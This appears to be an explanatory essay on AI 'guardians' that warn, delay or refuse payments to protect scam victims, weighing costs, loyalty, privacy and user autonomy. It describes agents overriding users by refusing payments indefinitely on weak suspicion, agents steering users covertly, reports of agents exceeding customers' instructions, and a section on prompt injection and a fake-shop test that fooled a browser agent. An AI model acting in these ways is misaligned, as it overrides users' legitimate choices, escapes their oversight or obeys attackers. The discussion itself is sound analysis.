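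In Chicago, data law barely restricts the model. If trained bank employees act on its output by reporting suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to the authorities, the federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects them from liability as long as they report in good faith. The bank's greater legal risk is a claim of age discrimination. The Illinois Human Rights Act counts banks as public accommodations and protects people aged 40 and over, so the customer could argue that a hold triggered partly by her age denied her equal service. A court would have to decide whether a delay meant to protect her was a denial of equal service. If she was scammed, federal law on electronic payments would probably not help her, because she made the transfer herself.

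The bank could avoid most of these disputes by removing her age and pharmacy purchases from the profile and relying on the payment to a new contact. But it would then know nothing about her risk until she first tried to pay that contact.

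## What should an AI guardian be allowed to do for the person it protects?

An AI guardian is an AI system that watches over a person's dealings and may warn, delay or refuse on their behalf. By late 2026, several common products do part of this work. An AI agent that reads a customer's email could notice a new contact months before she first tries to send that contact money.

### Guardians already in use

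Google's Pixel phones can listen for scams during calls. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, a model on the phone alerts the user with a sound, a vibration and a notification when a scam seems likely. The user can end the call, or tap "Not a scam" and keep talking. The feature is off until the user turns it on, and the audio never leaves the phone. Google warns that the feature is not 100% accurate but gives no error rates.

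The feature never runs on calls with saved contacts, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. This keeps it out of family conversations, but a victim who has been getting calls from a romance scammer for three months has probably saved the scammer's number too, so the feature would not run on those calls. Unreleased code described by Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026) in *Samsung prepares Scam Detection and deepfake alerts for calls* suggests that Samsung may extend similar alerts to WhatsApp and Telegram calls.

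Android phones also impose a 30-second delay, with a warning, when a user opens a participating banking app while sharing the screen on a call with an unsaved number. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* reports that the British pilot helped thousands of users end such calls, though some of those calls may have been genuine.

Android refuses a few requests outright. Since December 2026, it has blocked users from turning on Developer options, a menu of advanced settings, during a call with an unknown contact (Sharma, 2026, *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*). It already stopped them from switching off Google's malware scanner during such calls (Kade, 2026, *Android December Scam Protections*). These blocks are easy to defend because anyone with a good reason to change the setting can hang up and change it. They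 also apply to everyone, so Google doesn't need to work out who is vulnerable.

Some banks offer an assistant that gives a second opinion. In October 2025, the British bank Starling introduced Scam Intelligence. Customers upload pictures of an online listing or a seller's messages, and Google's Gemini model checks them for signs of fraud. The tool helps only customers who already have doubts, so Mr S in Jersey would have had no reason to open it.

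General-purpose agents can also spend money. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items and total, then approves them with a fingerprint or face scan, and the agent never receives the real card number. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta's agent, Muse, also needs separate approval for each purchase, and users can let it read their email without letting it send any.

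These approvals protect users from an agent that buys the wrong thing. They do little against an authorised payment scam, because the victim wants to pay and will approve the payment. They may also become rarer. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to hand purchases over entirely to an agent, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods.

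### Chatbots that guess age and distress

Some chatbots already change their behaviour based on inferences about the user. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. It said its model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. If the prediction is uncertain, the account gets the teenagers' version, which restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

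The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The system can also mistake adults for minors, and even a low error rate would affect many people. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users. If 90% were adults and the system misclassified 1% of those, about 10.8 million adults would get the teenagers' version.

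An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can prove their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the company Persona checks an identity document or a selfie and deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and then stops running predictions on the account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* objects that adults have to hand over more personal details to correct OpenAI's mistake. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI has called the system a "privacy compromise for adults" but considers the compromise worthwhile.

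The appeal works because people can prove their age with a document. A woman whom an agent suspects of being deceived has no document to prove that she isn't. Showing that her payee exists wouldn't prove it, because many victims could show that too.

Distress is even harder to estimate. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would flag 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 others, so only about 12% of those flagged would be at risk. That is good enough for showing someone a helpline number, but it would be a poor basis for calling their family.

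Since September 2025, OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its software detects signs of acute distress and a trained reviewer agrees. For adults, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering letting users name someone for ChatGPT to contact in a severe case, and it introduced a feature called Trusted Contact in May 2026.

### Whose guardian is it?

A guardian may answer to the bank, the company that makes the AI, or the user, and each has different reasons to interrupt a payment. The next table applies the earlier threshold formula to a payment of S$20,000, using invented costs and savings for each party and assuming that delaying a scam payment saves half the money on average.

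| Guardian answers to | Own cost of delaying a genuine payment | Own saving from delaying a scam | Delays when the chance of a scam is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | S$200 | S$10,000 | 2% |
| A bank that must refund half of losses | S$50 | S$5,000 | 1% |
| A bank that refunds nothing | S$50 | S$100 | 33% |
| An AI provider with no liability | S$5 | S$20 | 20% |
| An AI provider that must refund half of losses | S$5 | S$5,020 | 0.1% |

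An AI provider with no liability would interrupt too rarely, since it loses little beyond some bad publicity when a user is scammed. If a new law made it refund half the loss, it would interrupt almost any large payment. A legislator who wants providers to use a threshold for interrupting close to the user's own would also have to make them pay for needless delays.

The provider's other businesses may also give it a reason not to warn the user. In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and overly inclusive. It reportedly banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. These figures concern advertising, not Muse, but a company that waits for that much certainty before banning an advertiser may not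 be the best judge of when to warn a shopper about one. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. That promise limits what advertisers can learn from the conversations, but Meta still has a reason to want the advertisers' sales to go through.

Guardians that serve different parties can also obstruct each other. Charles Schwab, an American broker, blocks outside agents that try to log in to customers' accounts, and JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America impose similar limits, as Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*. Schwab says this protects its clients and the firm. The banks have some reason for concern, since Axios reported that some agents appeared to go beyond customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the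 report (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). By contrast, Robinhood, another broker, lets customers connect agents that trade shares without asking the customer to approve each trade.

When a bank blocks AI agents, a guardian that may have read the scammer's messages is cut off from the institution that can hold the money. Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that if a customer gets round the block by giving an agent her password, American payment rules can make her responsible for what the agent does with it.

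### Would a duty of loyalty help?

Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that designers make AI systems put users' interests first, minimise conflicts of interest and disclose any that remain. They discuss ways to achieve this, from competition between companies to strict regulation. Whoever built it, a loyal agent would use the first row of the table.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, sets out a procedure for designing and auditing AI that must act as a fiduciary. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a trustee, whom the law requires to act for another person with loyalty and care. The designer studies the setting, identifies the people the system serves, and works out what is in their best interests. The system must then be loyal to those interests and take as much care as the setting requires.

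The procedure forces a designer to decide who the agent is for. If a daughter pays for her mother's agent, the agent might report to the daughter without the mother realising. Under a fiduciary duty owed to the mother, paying for the agent would not entitle the daughter to those reports.

"Best interests" is a difficult standard because fiduciaries differ in how far they follow instructions. A trustee managing a child's money uses their own judgement about what is good for the child. A lawyer advises an adult client and then generally carries out the client's lawful instructions, even foolish ones. An agent built on the trustee's model could refuse a payment on the grounds that the user would be better off keeping the money, which would be hard paternalism if she knows what she is doing. The lawyer's model suits a competent adult better.

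Lina Khan and David Pozen raised another objection, about online platforms, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They doubt that a company can be loyal to its users while its managers owe duties to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users' data. The objection is strongest for agents funded by advertising or commissions. Constantin notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but nothing obliges it to keep that policy.

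Loyalty to the user can't be an agent's only duty either. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, count an assistant as misaligned if it unduly favours itself, the user, the developer or society over any of the others. An agent that loyally made Charlie's transfers in Singapore, for example, would have helped to launder other victims' money.

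None of these proposals determines how much a delay costs the user. Loyalty requires the designer to count the user's costs instead of the company's, but the user might put the cost of a delay at S$200 or at S$2,000.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat users' choices. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to voice concern about a choice that endangers only the user, but to respect the user's autonomy. It also forbids them to steer users towards their own agenda, whether by manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. Models acting as agents are supposed to stay within a scope of action agreed with the user.

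Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude (January 2026) takes a similar position. If someone wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against the people using it. Claude should also avoid guessing a user's age from inconclusive clues.

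Rules like these work well for a user who wants to gamble and knows the odds. They are harder to apply to a romance scam, because respecting the victim's choice could mean sending the money as she instructed or protecting the purpose she thinks it will serve. Both companies clearly allow the agent to warn her. Whether it should then wait before sending the money, and for how long, is mostly a matter of judgement. The companies can also change the rules at any time, and a user who loses money because a model did not follow the rules may have no way to enforce them.

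### A payment of S$20,000

Suppose a 78-year-old woman tells her agent to send S$20,000 to a new payee, and the agent estimates a 5% chance that it's a scam. The next table compares five responses for two kinds of user: one who doesn't much mind waiting, and one whose seller will back out if the payment is delayed or who hates having to justify herself. The costs and effects are again invented.

| Response | Share of loss saved | Cost if genuine: first user | Net benefit: first user | Cost if genuine: second user | Net benefit: second user |
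|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her | 5% | S$1 | S$49 | S$5 | S$45 |
| Ask about the payee | 25% | S$20 | S$231 | S$100 | S$155 |
| Call a trusted contact | 35% | S$100 | S$255 | S$1,000 | −S$600 |
| Delay the payment | 50% | S$200 | S$310 | S$2,000 | −S$1,400 |
| Refuse | 60% | S$2,000 | −S$1,300 | S$5,000 | −S$4,150 |

Delaying saves S$500 on average (5% of S$10,000), but 95% of the time it holds up a genuine payment. It is worthwhile only if holding up a genuine payment costs the user less than about S$526, which makes it the best response for the first user and a bad one for the second. Warning and asking are worthwhile for both users, and refusing is wrong for both.

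The answers to these questions also change the estimate, an advantage of asking that the table leaves out. Of 1,000 payments like this one, 50 are scams. Suppose 35 of the 50 victims and 48 of the 950 genuine payers give a worrying answer, for example that they have never met the payee or that the payee wants the payment kept secret. The chance of a scam is then 42% (35 in 83) among people who give a worrying answer and 1.6% (15 in 917) among the rest.

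The agent can now delay the payments in the first group, because 42% is well above both users' thresholds (2% and 17%). It can let the others through, because 1.6% is below both. The disagreement about how bad a delay is no longer affects the decision. Real answers would separate people less clearly, especially if a scammer had coached the victim. Even so, an agent should normally ask before it delays anything.

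An agent's delay also differs from a bank's. If the woman can open her banking app and make the payment herself, the agent's refusal only delays her by five minutes and probably prevents much less than half of the loss. If her eyesight is poor and she does all her banking through the agent, a refusal stops her almost as completely as a frozen account would. The more a person depends on an agent, the stronger its reasons for blocking a payment need to be.

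### Who sets the cost of a delay?

The woman should set it, because she bears most of the burden and only she knows how much she minds. Few people could put a dollar figure on being doubted, but when she sets up the agent she could answer a practical question, such as whether she would accept a one-day delay before it sends more than S$5,000 to someone new.

Many people will skip the question, so the provider's default matters. Brief measures that barely inconvenience users, such as a warning or a 30-second pause, can reasonably be on by default. A delay of a day or more should require the user's agreement. Google leaves its call alerts off by default, though, presumably because listening to calls is intrusive even when the alert itself is only a minor interruption.

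The agent should not use her age to estimate how much an intervention would burden her. Age may be some evidence of how likely a scam is, if the figures support it, but a 78-year-old doesn't mind being doubted any less than a 40-year-old does. A designer who assumes that older people have more time to wait is giving their freedom less weight.

The 5% estimate may already reflect her age. Suppose the agent would put the chance at 1.5% for a 40-year-old with the same messages and the same payee. For a user with a delay cost of S$200, the threshold is 2%, so the agent would be delaying the payment only because of her age. She should be able to find that out. An agent with access to her email will often have better evidence. If her inbox contains a roofer's quote for S$20,000 and photographs of the leak, her age adds very little.

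### When the user's capacity is declining

An agent might notice that the person it protects has asked the same question four times this week or paid a bill twice. These signs make it more likely that someone is deceiving her and less certain that she has understood the payment, but they could also come from a new medicine or a bad week.

The agent could ask her to explain in her own words what the payment is for and what would happen if the payee were lying. Her answer bears on whether she can understand and weigh this particular decision, which is the question in capacity law. If she can't answer, the agent has a reason to wait and to suggest that she talk to someone she trusts. But that doesn't establish that she lacks capacity, and the agent shouldn't treat all her later instructions as suspect.

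The best time for the agent to act is while she is still well, when it can suggest a power of attorney and ask what she would want it to do if it noticed such signs. She might want it to tell her first, then her son after a week, and never her neighbour. If her son later becomes her attorney and she loses the capacity to decide on large payments, he can instruct the agent on those, and she can still buy groceries without his approval.

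The agent could also hide the person's decline. By paying bills on time and correcting mistakes, it would remove some of the signs that families and banks rely on. In the Lloyds data, customers who were losing capacity logged in less often and reset their PINs more. An agent could keep logins and PIN resets looking normal for years.

### What an agent can see

The agent's main advantage over a bank is that it can see more context. HSBC understood the "Alice" payments only after a daughter phoned. An agent with access to Mr S's email and messages might have seen the whole romance, including the first request for money.

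The same access produces a far more intimate record than a bank's vulnerability score. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International takes OpenAI's example of an agent that looks through a user's calendar and email, and asks what happens to the data of family members and employers. If Alice were real, she would never have agreed to let a model assess her letters for signs of fraud. Someone who stole the agent's notes could learn which approach has worked on the user before.

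Processing data on the phone, as Google does for calls, reduces this risk. But an agent like Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, so the data has to be on the company's servers, at least for the current task.

### Steering without blocking

When a bank holds a payment, the customer can see that it has done so and complain. An agent could interfere less visibly, by putting a doubtful seller at the bottom of a list, describing an investment in discouraging words, or failing to remind the user about a call with "Alice". The user might never find out.

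These methods could be effective. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or the model, which in some debates received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, sex and political leaning. In the debates where one side was more persuasive, the model with those facts won 64% of the time against people. An agent that has read ten years of someone's email would have far more information about them, but talking someone out of a romance is harder than changing a stranger's mind about a debate topic.

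This ability to persuade could help victims. Five officers spent hours failing to persuade the woman in Singapore who lost S$130,000, and a patient agent that knew her history might have found an argument she accepted. The objection is to hidden influence, so the agent should make its case openly. Anthropic's constitution offers a usable test: something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. If the agent tells a shopper, "I put this seller last because three buyers reported that nothing arrived", she can disagree and choose that seller anyway.

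### When the scammer deceives the agent

Scammers can target the agent as well as the user. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, to spot such attacks, required confirmation before important actions and blocked bank transfers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*.

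Ordinary lies can deceive AI agents too. In *Scamlexity* (2025), the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told the agent in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some attempts, the agent filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it treated the shop as suspicious or left the user to finish the purchase. Both agents and the tools for making fake shops have improved since then.

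A scammer can earn more by deceiving an agent than by deceiving a person, because a forged invoice that gets past one copy of a popular agent may get past millions of others, while a story that fools one person may not fool another. The agent's reassurance also makes the scam more convincing. A user who hears that her agent has checked the payee may stop checking for herself, and her bank may take her confidence as a sign that the payment is genuine.

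For this reason, an agent should not be able to switch off another guardian's checks. If the woman's agent approves the payee but her bank doesn't, the bank should still ask her directly. This will cause some duplicated questions and needless refusals. Constantin reports that fraud systems already decline some legitimate purchases because an agent made them.

### Rules for an AI guardian

Limits agreed in advance are the best starting point, because the user sets them before anyone is deceiving her and so authorizes the agent to interfere later. A limit based only on the amount is too crude, though. A cap of S$5,000 a month would block a house deposit but allow a scam that takes S$4,000 a month for years. A better limit would also take account of the payee and count everything she has sent to that person.

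The agent should disclose any vulnerability score or scam estimate that affects what it does, along with the main reasons and whether age was one of them. From a message such as "About one in 20 payments like this is a scam", the user can learn both the risk and that her payment is probably fine. The agent can withhold details that would help a scammer avoid detection, such as which phrase triggered the alert, but it should still disclose that a score exists. If the score were secret, she couldn't correct an error behind it, such as a record of a bereavement that never happened.

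If she still wants to make a payment after hearing the evidence, she should be able to override the agent after a delay. The delay could be a day for S$20,000 and nothing for S$50. This will fail against patient scammers, as bank holds do, and some people will lose their savings despite a clear warning. But without an override, the agent could refuse a competent adult indefinitely on a 5% suspicion, and 19 out of 20 such refusals would be mistakes. The agent should refuse permanently only if it has strong evidence of a crime, such as confirmed reports from other victims who paid the same account. Even then, it should tell her that it has refused instead of pretending that the payment failed.

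The agent should contact a third party only if she has consented beforehand, for a stated purpose. Someone who wants her sister to know if she is suicidal may not want that sister to know about her investments. Requiring consent also lets her exclude people, such as a relative she doesn't trust with money. The agent should pass on as little as possible, perhaps only a suggestion to ring her, and should tell her that it has made contact. An immediate danger to life may justify contact without consent, but a loss of money rarely would. The agent could instead ask the bank to look again at the payment, if she has agreed to that too.

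An independent appeal is the hardest of these rules to put into practice. British bank customers can complain to an ombudsman, but a company that supplies an agent without handling payments may fall outside such schemes. OpenAI's age appeal is independent only in that another company checks the document. An ombudsman also takes weeks or months, and by then a seller may have found another buyer, so the override is the practical remedy for a single payment. An appeal would be more useful to someone whose payments the agent keeps interrupting. A reviewer outside the company could see that all 14 payments interrupted in a year were genuine and order the company to correct the profile that caused the interruptions.
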